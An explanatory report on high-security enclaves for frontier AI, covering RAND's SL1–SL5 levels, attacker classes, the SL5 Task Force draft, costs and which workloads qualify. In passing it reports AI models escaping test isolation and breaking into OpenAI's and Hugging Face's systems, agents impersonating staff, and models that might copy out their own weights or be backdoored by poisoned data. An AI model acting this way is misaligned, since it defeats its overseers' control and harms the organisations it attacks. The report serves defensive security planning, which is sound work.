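# High-security computing facilities for AI: which workloads need them, how they work and what they cost

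## What a high-security AI enclave is

A high-security AI enclave is a computing facility, or a separate part of one, where an organisation trains or runs AI models behind defences meant to withstand the intelligence services of powerful states. Most AI work happens in commercial data centres with ordinary commercial security. Enclaves for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, still exist largely as designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out one such design in a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

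### Inside an ordinary AI data centre

The most important machines are accelerators, chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator has very fast memory in the same package, and several share a server with a host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. One kind of link connects accelerators within a rack, and another connects the racks. With enough links of both kinds, tens of thousands of accelerators can work on a single job as if they were one computer.

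*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, calls all this the computing zone and places three more zones around it. The storage zone holds training data and finished models. Users' requests arrive through the access zone, which faces the internet, and administrators configure and monitor the machines from the management zone.

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people are constantly repairing these machines. The software comes from chip makers, cloud companies and volunteers. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package among the components that PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, depends on. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators remotely restart the machine or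 replace its lowest-level software, whatever the operating system is doing. An intruder who takes over that controller can bypass many of the server's other defences.

### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular uses and add much of its safety behaviour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds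 of millions of dollars.

Inference means running a trained model. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerators fetch the weights they need from memory again.

An owner can encrypt a model's weights on a disk, but the accelerators need the unencrypted numbers to run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that the computation needs full access to the weights, the user's input and the model's output. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 they were not mature enough for AI inference. Any model in service therefore has a readable copy of its weights in chip memory.

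That copy can be small enough to fit on a portable drive. A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) at 8 bits each takes up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte. Real models fall in the same range. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released for public download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them at about 4 bits, and takes up roughly 1.56 terabytes according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) page describes a text-only version that others have shrunk to an average of under 2.7 bits per parameter, or about 60% of the original size. Shrinking a model this way usually lowers its quality somewhat, but a thief might accept that, so a defender who relies on the file being large should plan around the smaller size.

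A terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. The owner still has the original afterwards, so nothing is visibly missing.

Few other assets cost so much to produce and so little to use as model weights. For this reason, the research organisation RAND concentrated on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) behind the task force's name. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights needs the computing power, data and research all over again. A thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and hardware for inference, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

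The price per token slightly overstates what a thief gains, because the thief needs a large cluster of accelerators to get much use out of a model the size of Kimi K3. That is a minor obstacle for a state. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) adds that anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safety training, which leaves the thief with a less restricted model than paying customers have.

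The owner also cannot undo the loss. RAND cites two irreversible leaks, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, and ranks at least one of the leaked models among the best of its day. If a developer publishes the weights on purpose, as Moonshot did, guarding any particular copy is pointless.

The size of model weights helps the defender. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a document. Most people who work with a model also only need to send it inputs and get outputs back, without free access to its weights. An enclave is therefore designed to keep the weights locked in one place and let everyone else work through a narrow interface.

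### Two things called an enclave

"Enclave" has two meanings in this field. In chip design, an enclave is a protected area inside a processor. The hardware blocks even the machine's own operating system from accessing the area's memory, and the chip can produce a signed proof of which software is running there. The technical name is trusted execution environment, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that people sometimes call it a secure enclave. Amazon sells a version called Nitro Enclaves.

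The other kind of enclave is a physical space. Thiergart and colleagues describe a large isolated network, possibly spread over several sites, that contains several "weight enclaves". Each weight enclave occupies a single facility, and every system that needs direct access to the protected weights must be inside one.

In this report, "enclave" means the facility, and the protected area inside a chip is called a trusted execution environment. The distinction matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer cloud machines with trusted execution environments. Renting one hides a customer's data from the machine's operator, but it does not add guards to the building or disconnect it from the internet. The kind of facility Thiergart and colleagues have in mind would use protected chips as one of many layers of security.

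### What an enclave protects, and from whom

Model weights are the obvious thing to put in an enclave. Research methods are another, but they fit much less well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines these methods, meaning the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of them could do the same work with an eighth of the computing power. But a method may amount to a few lines of code, and copies exist in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Putting the computers in a sealed building helps protect the code but does little to stop researchers from discussing the methods with friends.

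Customers' data is a third asset. A hospital or a defence ministry may care little about the model's weights but a great deal about what its staff type into the model. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way problem of trust in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights kept safe, and the data centre's operator has to worry about malicious code from either of them. Another reason to protect the model's answers is that an outsider with enough of them can train a cheaper imitation of the model without access to the weights, a technique called distillation.

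The last asset is the integrity of the model's behaviour. An attacker who cannot copy a model may still be able to corrupt it, for instance by adding poisoned examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves in response to a particular cue. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart gives this more importance than most discussions of stolen weights do. A rival country that already has equally good models gains little from theft but has more incentive to sabotage, and slow, covert damage could make the victim lose its lead permanently. Sabotage also calls for different defences, because limiting what leaves a building does not stop poisoned data from coming in.

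Enclave designers start with outside attackers who are more capable than most companies plan for. Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, techniques years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades.

The second source of threat is insiders, the employees, contractors and administrators who already have access and sell it, lose it or give it up under pressure. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what the most capable states can do, but they generally agreed that the insider risk was significant and deserved serious effort. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

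The model itself is also a potential threat. If it has faulty goals, or an attacker has tampered with it, it could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the building. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, as insiders because they work with real credentials on real systems. Many defences against spies also work against models, such as a cap on outgoing data. But the first version of the task force's standard contains no measures specifically for this threat. Thiergart, who co-leads the group, doubts that any facility could contain a superhuman system indefinitely, and argues for strong containment to gain time.

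### One request, followed twice

Suppose an engineer wants a model to look for security flaws in some code.

With an ordinary cloud service, the engineer pastes the code into a browser at home. The text crosses the internet, normally encrypted, and arrives at an AI gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks the account, filters the request for forbidden content, counts tokens for billing and picks a server with spare capacity. It often logs both the request and the answer. On the server, the host processor passes the text to accelerators that already have the weights in memory. The accelerators generate the answer token by token, and it returns by the same route, usually within seconds or minutes.

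Unless the server uses a trusted execution environment, an administrator with full control of the host can in principle read the engineer's code, and perhaps the weights. The same hardware may also serve other customers, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears an accelerator's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. Because the service has to be reachable from the internet, attackers anywhere can try to reach the weights through the machines that connect them to it. Each of those machines has defences, but an intruder can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

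In an enclave of the kind Thiergart and colleagues describe, the network has no connection to the outside, so the engineer cannot use the model from home. They have to go to a site on that network, pass through a double-door entrance and sit at a wired terminal in a room where phones and other wireless devices are forbidden. Before the code can enter the enclave, it waits in a separate staging area until automated tools and a human reviewer have checked it for hidden attacks on the model.

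The request goes from the terminal to the weight enclave, which runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The request arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host processor from the relevant memory before decrypting it. The accelerator then processes the request and encrypts the answer before the host regains access. If the chips met the standard's requirements, someone with full control of the host would see only encrypted data, but current commercial chips do not fully meet them.

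The answer leaves the weight enclave over a link whose maximum speed is fixed in hardware. To save capacity, the operator may first remove the working notes that many models produce before their final answer. A thousand-word answer in plain text is about six kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is the size of roughly 170 million such answers. A link fast enough for a day's questions and answers can therefore be far too slow to steal the weights, even if an intruder controls every computer behind it.

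RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a related facility that only runs finished models. It relies on strict partitions and on data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. The tradeoff is limited connectivity and fixed software.

The engineer will also notice that the model in the enclave can draw only on its training and on material that staff have screened and brought inside, whereas a model in an ordinary cloud can fetch a company document or query a live database while it works on an answer. If somebody published a serious flaw in one of the engineer's software libraries that morning, the enclave model will probably have no information about it.

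## The five security levels and what each demands

Defences that stop a criminal gang may do nothing against an intelligence service, so anyone planning an enclave must first decide which attackers it has to stop. Planners usually use the scale in RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and matches each class with a security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class and anyone weaker.

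### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. The table shows roughly the most each class can put into a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional looking for easy targets |
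| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Routine operation by a leading intelligence service |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priority of one of the most capable states |

OC4 and OC5 operations also have legal cover and can intercept communications. The leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

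OC3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but may already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar level of investment.

### How likely each attack is to work

RAND then listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. The other five are: attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical entry; supply-chain attacks; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants. RAND included a method if it found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented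 thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

The experts came from government, the security industry and the AI companies themselves. They estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method, and RAND condensed their answers into a five-point scale on which each point covers 20 percentage points. Seven of the 38 rows, converted back to percentages, look like this:

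| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an insider | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
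| Reaching an air-gapped network digitally | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Side channels, such as a machine's stray radio signals | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

The assumed target is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus the specific defence the attack is meant to beat. An attack counts as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights. A real thief would often have to chain several attacks together, so these figures are not the chances of losing a model.

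The estimates are also least reliable for the attacks that matter most to an enclave designer. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes, but they disagreed about OC4 and OC5, and about spying, break-ins and supply chains. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack methods. RAND warns that the true figures may be higher, because advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

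To turn the estimates into levels, RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method that the defence blocks, then adjusted the results in rounds of consultation. According to the published scores, nine methods are not feasible for OC3 but are feasible for at least one class of state operation, though RAND's text puts the number at eight in one place and about a dozen in another. These methods include hired spies, side channels and armed break-ins, and they are the reason SL4 and SL5 look so different from the levels below.

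### SL1 to SL3

SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. A company meets much of the standard by renting from a modern cloud provider. The company also needs multifactor login, reasonably current software and a log of who accesses sensitive systems, and it needs to make a best effort to encrypt the weights.

SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, and mostly consists of applying well-known security measures everywhere. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops. A key management system holds the encryption keys, and guards control entry to the data centre. Outside reviewers examine the company's security. RAND left insiders out of this level's threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

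SL3 adds insiders and crime syndicates to the attackers a company must defend against. The company has to assume that an attacker already has access it doesn't know about, so it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes everyone else work through a software interface designed to prevent copying. More than one person must approve sensitive access, and staff monitor it as it happens. An elite outside team, given the system's design and code, tries to break in and also simulates an attack by a malicious employee. The company monitors its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioners. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

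The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter or looser, but the experts disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5.

### From SL3 to SL4

SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence services. The biggest change from SL3 is that the defender no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL3, a well-written program can enforce the rule that nobody copies the weights. But a state may know of flaws that nobody else does, including one in that program, so RAND calls for specialised hardware to enforce the rules at SL4.

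A physical device caps how fast data can leave the weight storage, and dedicated hardware handles every external connection. Hardware also protects the monitoring logs, so an intruder who controls the computers can't erase evidence of the intrusion. Where suitable chips exist, trusted execution environments protect the weights during use.

RAND calls for reducing security-critical code and equipment until people can review it comprehensively, often by hand. Staff with access use stripped-down devices that run only approved programs, and they leave their phones outside. The company regularly tries to steal its own weights, using automated tools and human testers.

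SL4 also changes how the company works. The company vets investors as well as employees, and occasionally tests employees' integrity. Its security team includes people who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find unknown software flaws themselves. Other departments can't pressure that team into compromises, and the company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. The number of independent security layers rises from two to four.

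RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do, and its experts disagreed about the most disruptive measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limits on output. Some thought these would be extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously disrupt normal work. No test had settled either question, so SL4 is more a compromise between experts than an empirical finding.

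### From SL4 to SL5

RAND makes a more cautious claim for SL5 than for SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The model's weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. Everyone who enters the room housing the machines is supervised. Engineers add random noise and delays to hide information that the machines' signals could leak, and the model takes the same time over every answer so that its timing doesn't leak information either. They also formally verify key hardware, proving mathematically that it behaves as designed. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. There is no procedure for recovering lost encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. Executives and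 people who handle sensitive material get personal protection.

Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. Even if a critical fault stops the system, an engineer is not allowed to plug in a laptop to diagnose it. RAND calls for eight independent layers of security, and for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence held in restricted compartments.

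Using many layers reduces the share of attacks that succeed. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, and the layers fail independently, one attack in four gets through two layers and one in 256 gets through eight. The layers are not independent if one administrator has authority over three of them, because a single bribe to that person can defeat all three.

Serving customers is the main unsolved problem at SL5. RAND exempted production use from full isolation because a commercial model has to answer requests from outside, and said that companies would need more research before they could serve a model at SL5. It suggested building something for AI models like a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses secret keys without releasing them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

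### Turning the scale into standards

RAND offered its lists as benchmarks rather than as an auditable standard. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is writing such a standard for the top level. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, after several months of work with about 100 technical contributors and a separate group of senior security figures. They thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, but note that being named doesn't imply endorsement.

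The SL5 draft consists of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue leave details for each organisation to specify. For example, one calls for double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 draft requires them at every way in or out of the protected zone. It also requires multifactor authentication at the doors and sensors that detect anyone following another person through. The June 2026 working version has 43 controls in 10 families.

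Those 43 measures cover only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A company could meet all of them and still be well short of SL5. Preparing them now is meant to let a company reach full SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues also extend RAND's protections to research software and the model's inputs and outputs, and they cover sabotage as well as theft. Their draft is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would get much of its value from models working internally, so it could cut them off from the internet without giving up its main business. That avoids RAND's problem with customers as long as the company is willing to keep its best model to itself. But the draft leaves basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether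 anyone can reliably detect attacks hidden in data.

RAND has since turned to SL3, the middle level of its scale. NIST's programme for a July workshop lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an SL3 standard, in the same session as Thiergart's talk on SL5 (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the workshop was part of the agency's work on standards, and the US government's AI Action Plan calls for new standards for high-security AI data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a separate framework for research methods, which lists 44 ways to steal them and has its own five levels.

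Existing government approvals don't match any one level. FedRAMP clears cloud services for US federal agencies, and its High baseline is for unclassified data whose loss would do severe harm. RAND lists compliance with that baseline as one of about 40 measures SL4 adds, so a cloud provider with FedRAMP High approval could still lack most of the others. The Pentagon's Impact Level 6 covers cloud systems with information classified up to Secret, a grade below the protection RAND wants at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on top of Impact Level 6, which includes FedRAMP High, but have not yet published the detailed mapping.

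The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI hardware needs. It identifies protection against stray electronic signals as one gap, since data centre standards rarely cover this well outside classified settings.

### Where AI companies stand

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outside judgement. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart pointed out that no public source states the companies' levels, and added that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. RAND's benchmark prohibits this from SL2 upwards, so at least some companies lacked a measure required even at SL2.

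Reported incidents also suggest that SL3 may be too high a rating. According to the same essay, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

A break-in to a company's messaging system does not necessarily endanger its model weights, and SL3 is partly meant to keep the two separate. But the April incident began with an outside contractor, and SL3 also requires suppliers' security to match the company's own. Neither incident did much to test the defences around the weights themselves.

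More recently, OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests, according to its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability, but the isolation was still supposed to hold. In the same paper, OpenAI asks governments to make AI developers secure the systems they control.

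Public commitments are a poor guide to how secure companies are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Anthropic's policy uses its own scale, and the company released Sonnet 4.5 under level ASL-3 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The ASL-3 security standard lists which attackers it covers and which it doesn't. The only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until a 2025 revision widened the exclusion, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. RAND's SL3 has to stop even a senior member of the research team, so the shared number doesn't mean the two standards are equivalent.

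Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February and has revised the new one several times since, most recently in July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues that some commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that slowed down alone might fall behind. The argument has some merit, but it means that the strongest protections now depend on an agreement among competitors.

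### Can anyone hold out against a state?

RAND doesn't give a probability or a time period for "likely". If a system stops 90% of OC4 operations and faces seven independent ones, the chance that at least one steals its weights is about 52%. If it stops 99% and faces 100, the chance is still about 63%. The leading states spread their operations over many targets, so no company should expect 100 a year, but a security level means little without an estimate of how many attempts the system must withstand.

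One reading of SL5 proposed in online debates is an 80 to 90% chance of keeping the weights safe for two years against a top-priority operation. Two years is a sensible period for a model that will soon be out of date. If the odds were the same in every two-year period, the chance of keeping the weights safe for ten years would be only 33 to 59%.

Some security practitioners think even that is out of reach for a file in constant use, and expect companies to weaken any measure that would work. RAND's SL5 benchmark gives them some support, because it calls for "Strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", and a completely isolated network has no external connections to limit. RAND's experts were just as divided. Their views ranged from SL3 being enough against every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Past attacks support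 the pessimists, since RAND's list of victims includes US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, but this record is biased because failed operations rarely become public.

Defenders of high security can reply that it doesn't need to stop every attack. If stealing a model takes an OC5 operation, the thief has to spend up to 100 times as much as an OC4 operation would cost, and use up one of the handful of OC5 operations it can run. Many states couldn't run one at all. Delaying a theft also helps, because training methods improve so quickly that two years later a similar model would be much cheaper to train from scratch.

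This reply is strong, but it has three weaknesses. RAND points out that a state's extra cost per attack can be far lower than the full price, because it reuses the same software flaws and infrastructure against many targets. A defender who counts on delay may not know when it has ended, because advanced intrusions go unnoticed for so long. Delay also protects less against sabotage, which can do its damage before anyone takes a copy.

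Even so, cost is a good argument for SL4, which would protect a model from most of the 100 or more operations that leading states can run each year. The case for SL5 is narrower. Spending $1 billion to steal a leading model makes little sense when developing one costs hundreds of millions, so the thief would need another reason, such as a lack of chips or a race in which months matter. Nevo, lead author of the RAND report that judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't produce this level of security, and proposes a national programme to make it possible.

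## Which workloads need the highest protection and which do not

SL5 would disrupt a company's work so much that few companies would run all their AI at that level. Enclave designers therefore propose a small, separate tier of highly secure computing for a few workloads, while the rest stay in ordinary data centres. A workload is any job that computers do with a model, such as training it, testing it or answering customers' questions.

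### The argument, premise by premise

Workloads differ enormously in how much harm a theft would do. Nobody gains anything by stealing the weights of a public model such as Kimi K3, but a state that stole a model able to do AI research on its own could use it to build better models. Even the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues reserves its strictest controls for "covered models", whose abilities pass a threshold that the company itself sets.

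The second premise is that top-level protection is costly and slow to work under. Hardly anyone disputes this. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's levels to research methods, they consulted 20 experts, starting with a workshop in May 2025. Both the experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its cost generally accepted that it was needed and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense for a particular organisation. OpenAI writes that securing the environments where it trains and tests models with strong hacking abilities has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

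If both premises are true, the strongest protection should go where a theft would do the most harm. But this conclusion also depends on a company knowing which workloads are dangerous before anyone steals them, and being able to keep them separate from everything else.

Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it. Nevo proposes small pilot facilities that could also serve as "emergency" shelters for such models. Separating workloads is harder, because a secret research project and a public chatbot may use the same weights.

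### A test for each workload

A workload belongs in the tier if:

(fall in probability of theft) × (loss from theft) > extra cost

All three terms have to cover the same period, such as a year. The fall in probability is the difference in the chance of theft between an ordinary data centre and the tier. The loss is the harm a thief could do with the stolen model beyond what the thief could have done without it. The extra cost includes slower work as well as buildings and guards.

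The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Unreleased model that automates AI research | Office assistant running a year-old model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of theft, ordinary data centre | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of theft, high-security tier | 5% | 5% |
| Loss from theft | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $3 billion | $15 million |
| Extra cost per year | $1 billion | $300 million |
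| Belongs in the tier? | Yes | No |

Both columns use the same chances of theft to show how much the result depends on the size of the loss. In practice, fewer attackers would try to steal the office assistant, so the case for giving it the highest protection is even weaker. The research model qualifies as long as the loss is at least about $6.7 billion, while the office assistant would qualify only if its loss reached $2 billion.

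The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the developer of the research model would bear only a quarter of the $20 billion loss, and other companies and the public the rest. The developer's expected saving is then $750 million a year, which is less than the $1 billion cost, so it would rationally leave the model in an ordinary data centre.

Nevo gives a reason to expect this. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields, includes public money for security measures that companies can't justify commercially.

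Nobody can estimate the loss from the theft of an AI system that does research to within a factor of ten, and a company that wants a subsidy has an incentive to pick a high number. The formula is therefore better for ranking workloads than for setting a budget. It also leaves out sabotage, which needs its own estimates of probability and loss.

### Workloads that might qualify

Unreleased models that can automate AI research have the strongest case for the highest protection, and they may arrive soon. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own next generation. Whoever steals such a model can use it to do AI research, and each improvement it makes can help with the next. The thief would still need computing power for experiments, so a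 state with few chips would gain less than one with many.

When a model with dangerous biological or hacking abilities runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests and ban users. A thief can remove those restrictions, so the loss from theft is what people can do with the unrestricted model that they couldn't do with the restricted one.

For biological weapons, the most worrying users of a stolen model may be small terrorist groups, which are much worse at hacking than states. They would gain far more from the model's help than a leading state, which already has its own scientists. SL3 or SL4 might be enough to keep them out. The case for SL5 then depends on the risk that a state steals the model and passes it on, or loses it to someone else. Models that can hack are different, because an intelligence service that stole one could use it immediately.

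Secure storage for one company's weights is also only a partial defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams can cheaply improve publicly available models, for instance by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose).

Military and intelligence agencies also need to protect the secrets their staff type into a model, such as targets, sources and plans. Governments already require approved buildings and networks for classified work, so the law decides many of these cases before anyone applies the formula. RAND recommends its secure inference facilities for national security and emergency response. An adversary could also tamper with an army's model so that it fails in a war, which is a danger even if the model's weights are public. But a defence ministry also does plenty of ordinary office work that doesn't need an enclave.

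### Customers with secret data

Many companies have begun asking for isolated AI. In June 2026 Anthropic started keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reports that Palantir, Nvidia and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton were among the large companies that demanded new guarantees or cut back their use.

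Anthropic says it keeps the data to check for misuse, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data by default. This hasn't reassured everyone, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes air-gapped servers as vital to some big AI users.

These customers mostly worry that the AI company itself will learn their trade secrets and help a competitor, or become one. A high-security enclave run by Anthropic wouldn't solve this problem, because it would keep out foreign spies but leave Anthropic in charge. OpenAI offers a contract under which it keeps none of the customer's data, and an agreement like that may satisfy some of them.

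Other companies are turning to sovereign AI, which means running models on hardware or cloud systems they control. Since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, these companies often use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Forlini notes that such models take more expertise to run and may be worse at tasks such as coding and financial analysis.

A private server is much easier to justify than an enclave. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) cites an IBM report that put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. If isolation cut a company's yearly chance of such a breach by ten percentage points, it would be worth about $500,000 a year. That might pay for some private hardware, but not for a guarded building and vetted staff.

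A few customers are far from the average because they hold secrets, such as the designs for a new weapon or an advanced chip, that could be worth billions to a foreign state. These customers may belong in the high-security tier. The others need to keep their data from their supplier, competitors and criminals, which SL2 or SL3 can largely do if the customer controls the machines.

### Models that might attack their surroundings

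The last workload that may need the highest protection is training or testing models that might attack the computers around them. OpenAI's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* names Anthropic and Meta as other developers that had such incidents. Epoch AI's page *Our latest work* reports that in October, agents in another company's test probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

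OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Here the danger is that the model escapes, so the formula needs the probability and cost of an escape instead of a theft. An air gap and strict control over the machines' software would help a great deal, but shielding against stray radio signals and background checks on investors would help much less. A developer could therefore isolate a risky test without paying for all of SL5. The full tier makes sense if the model is also worth stealing, which is probably true of a model good enough at hacking to threaten its own data centre.

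The security leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the study of AI attacks on a model's own host systems fifth for cost-effectiveness, but did not place it in their top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing to AI developers.

### What can stay in ordinary data centres

The weights of an open-weight model don't need to be kept secret, but its users may still need to protect other things. For example, a ministry that runs Kimi K3 on secret documents has to protect the documents and make sure that nobody has altered its copy of the model.

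Older models rarely need the highest protection either. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A stolen model that led the field two years ago may therefore be worse than one anyone can download for free. But a model with specialised training in biology could remain unmatched for longer, since general tests may not measure what makes it dangerous. An older model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make it, which the developer may still be using in its newest model.

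Most consumer and office use is drafting emails, summarising meetings, answering questions and writing routine code. Individual requests of this kind are seldom worth a state's attention. People doing this work also want the model to read their calendar, search the web and open shared files, and an enclave would block most of that access.

However, an office assistant may run on the company's best model. In that case, the model's weights might need an enclave even though the emails it handles do not.

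### A model is as safe as its least protected copy

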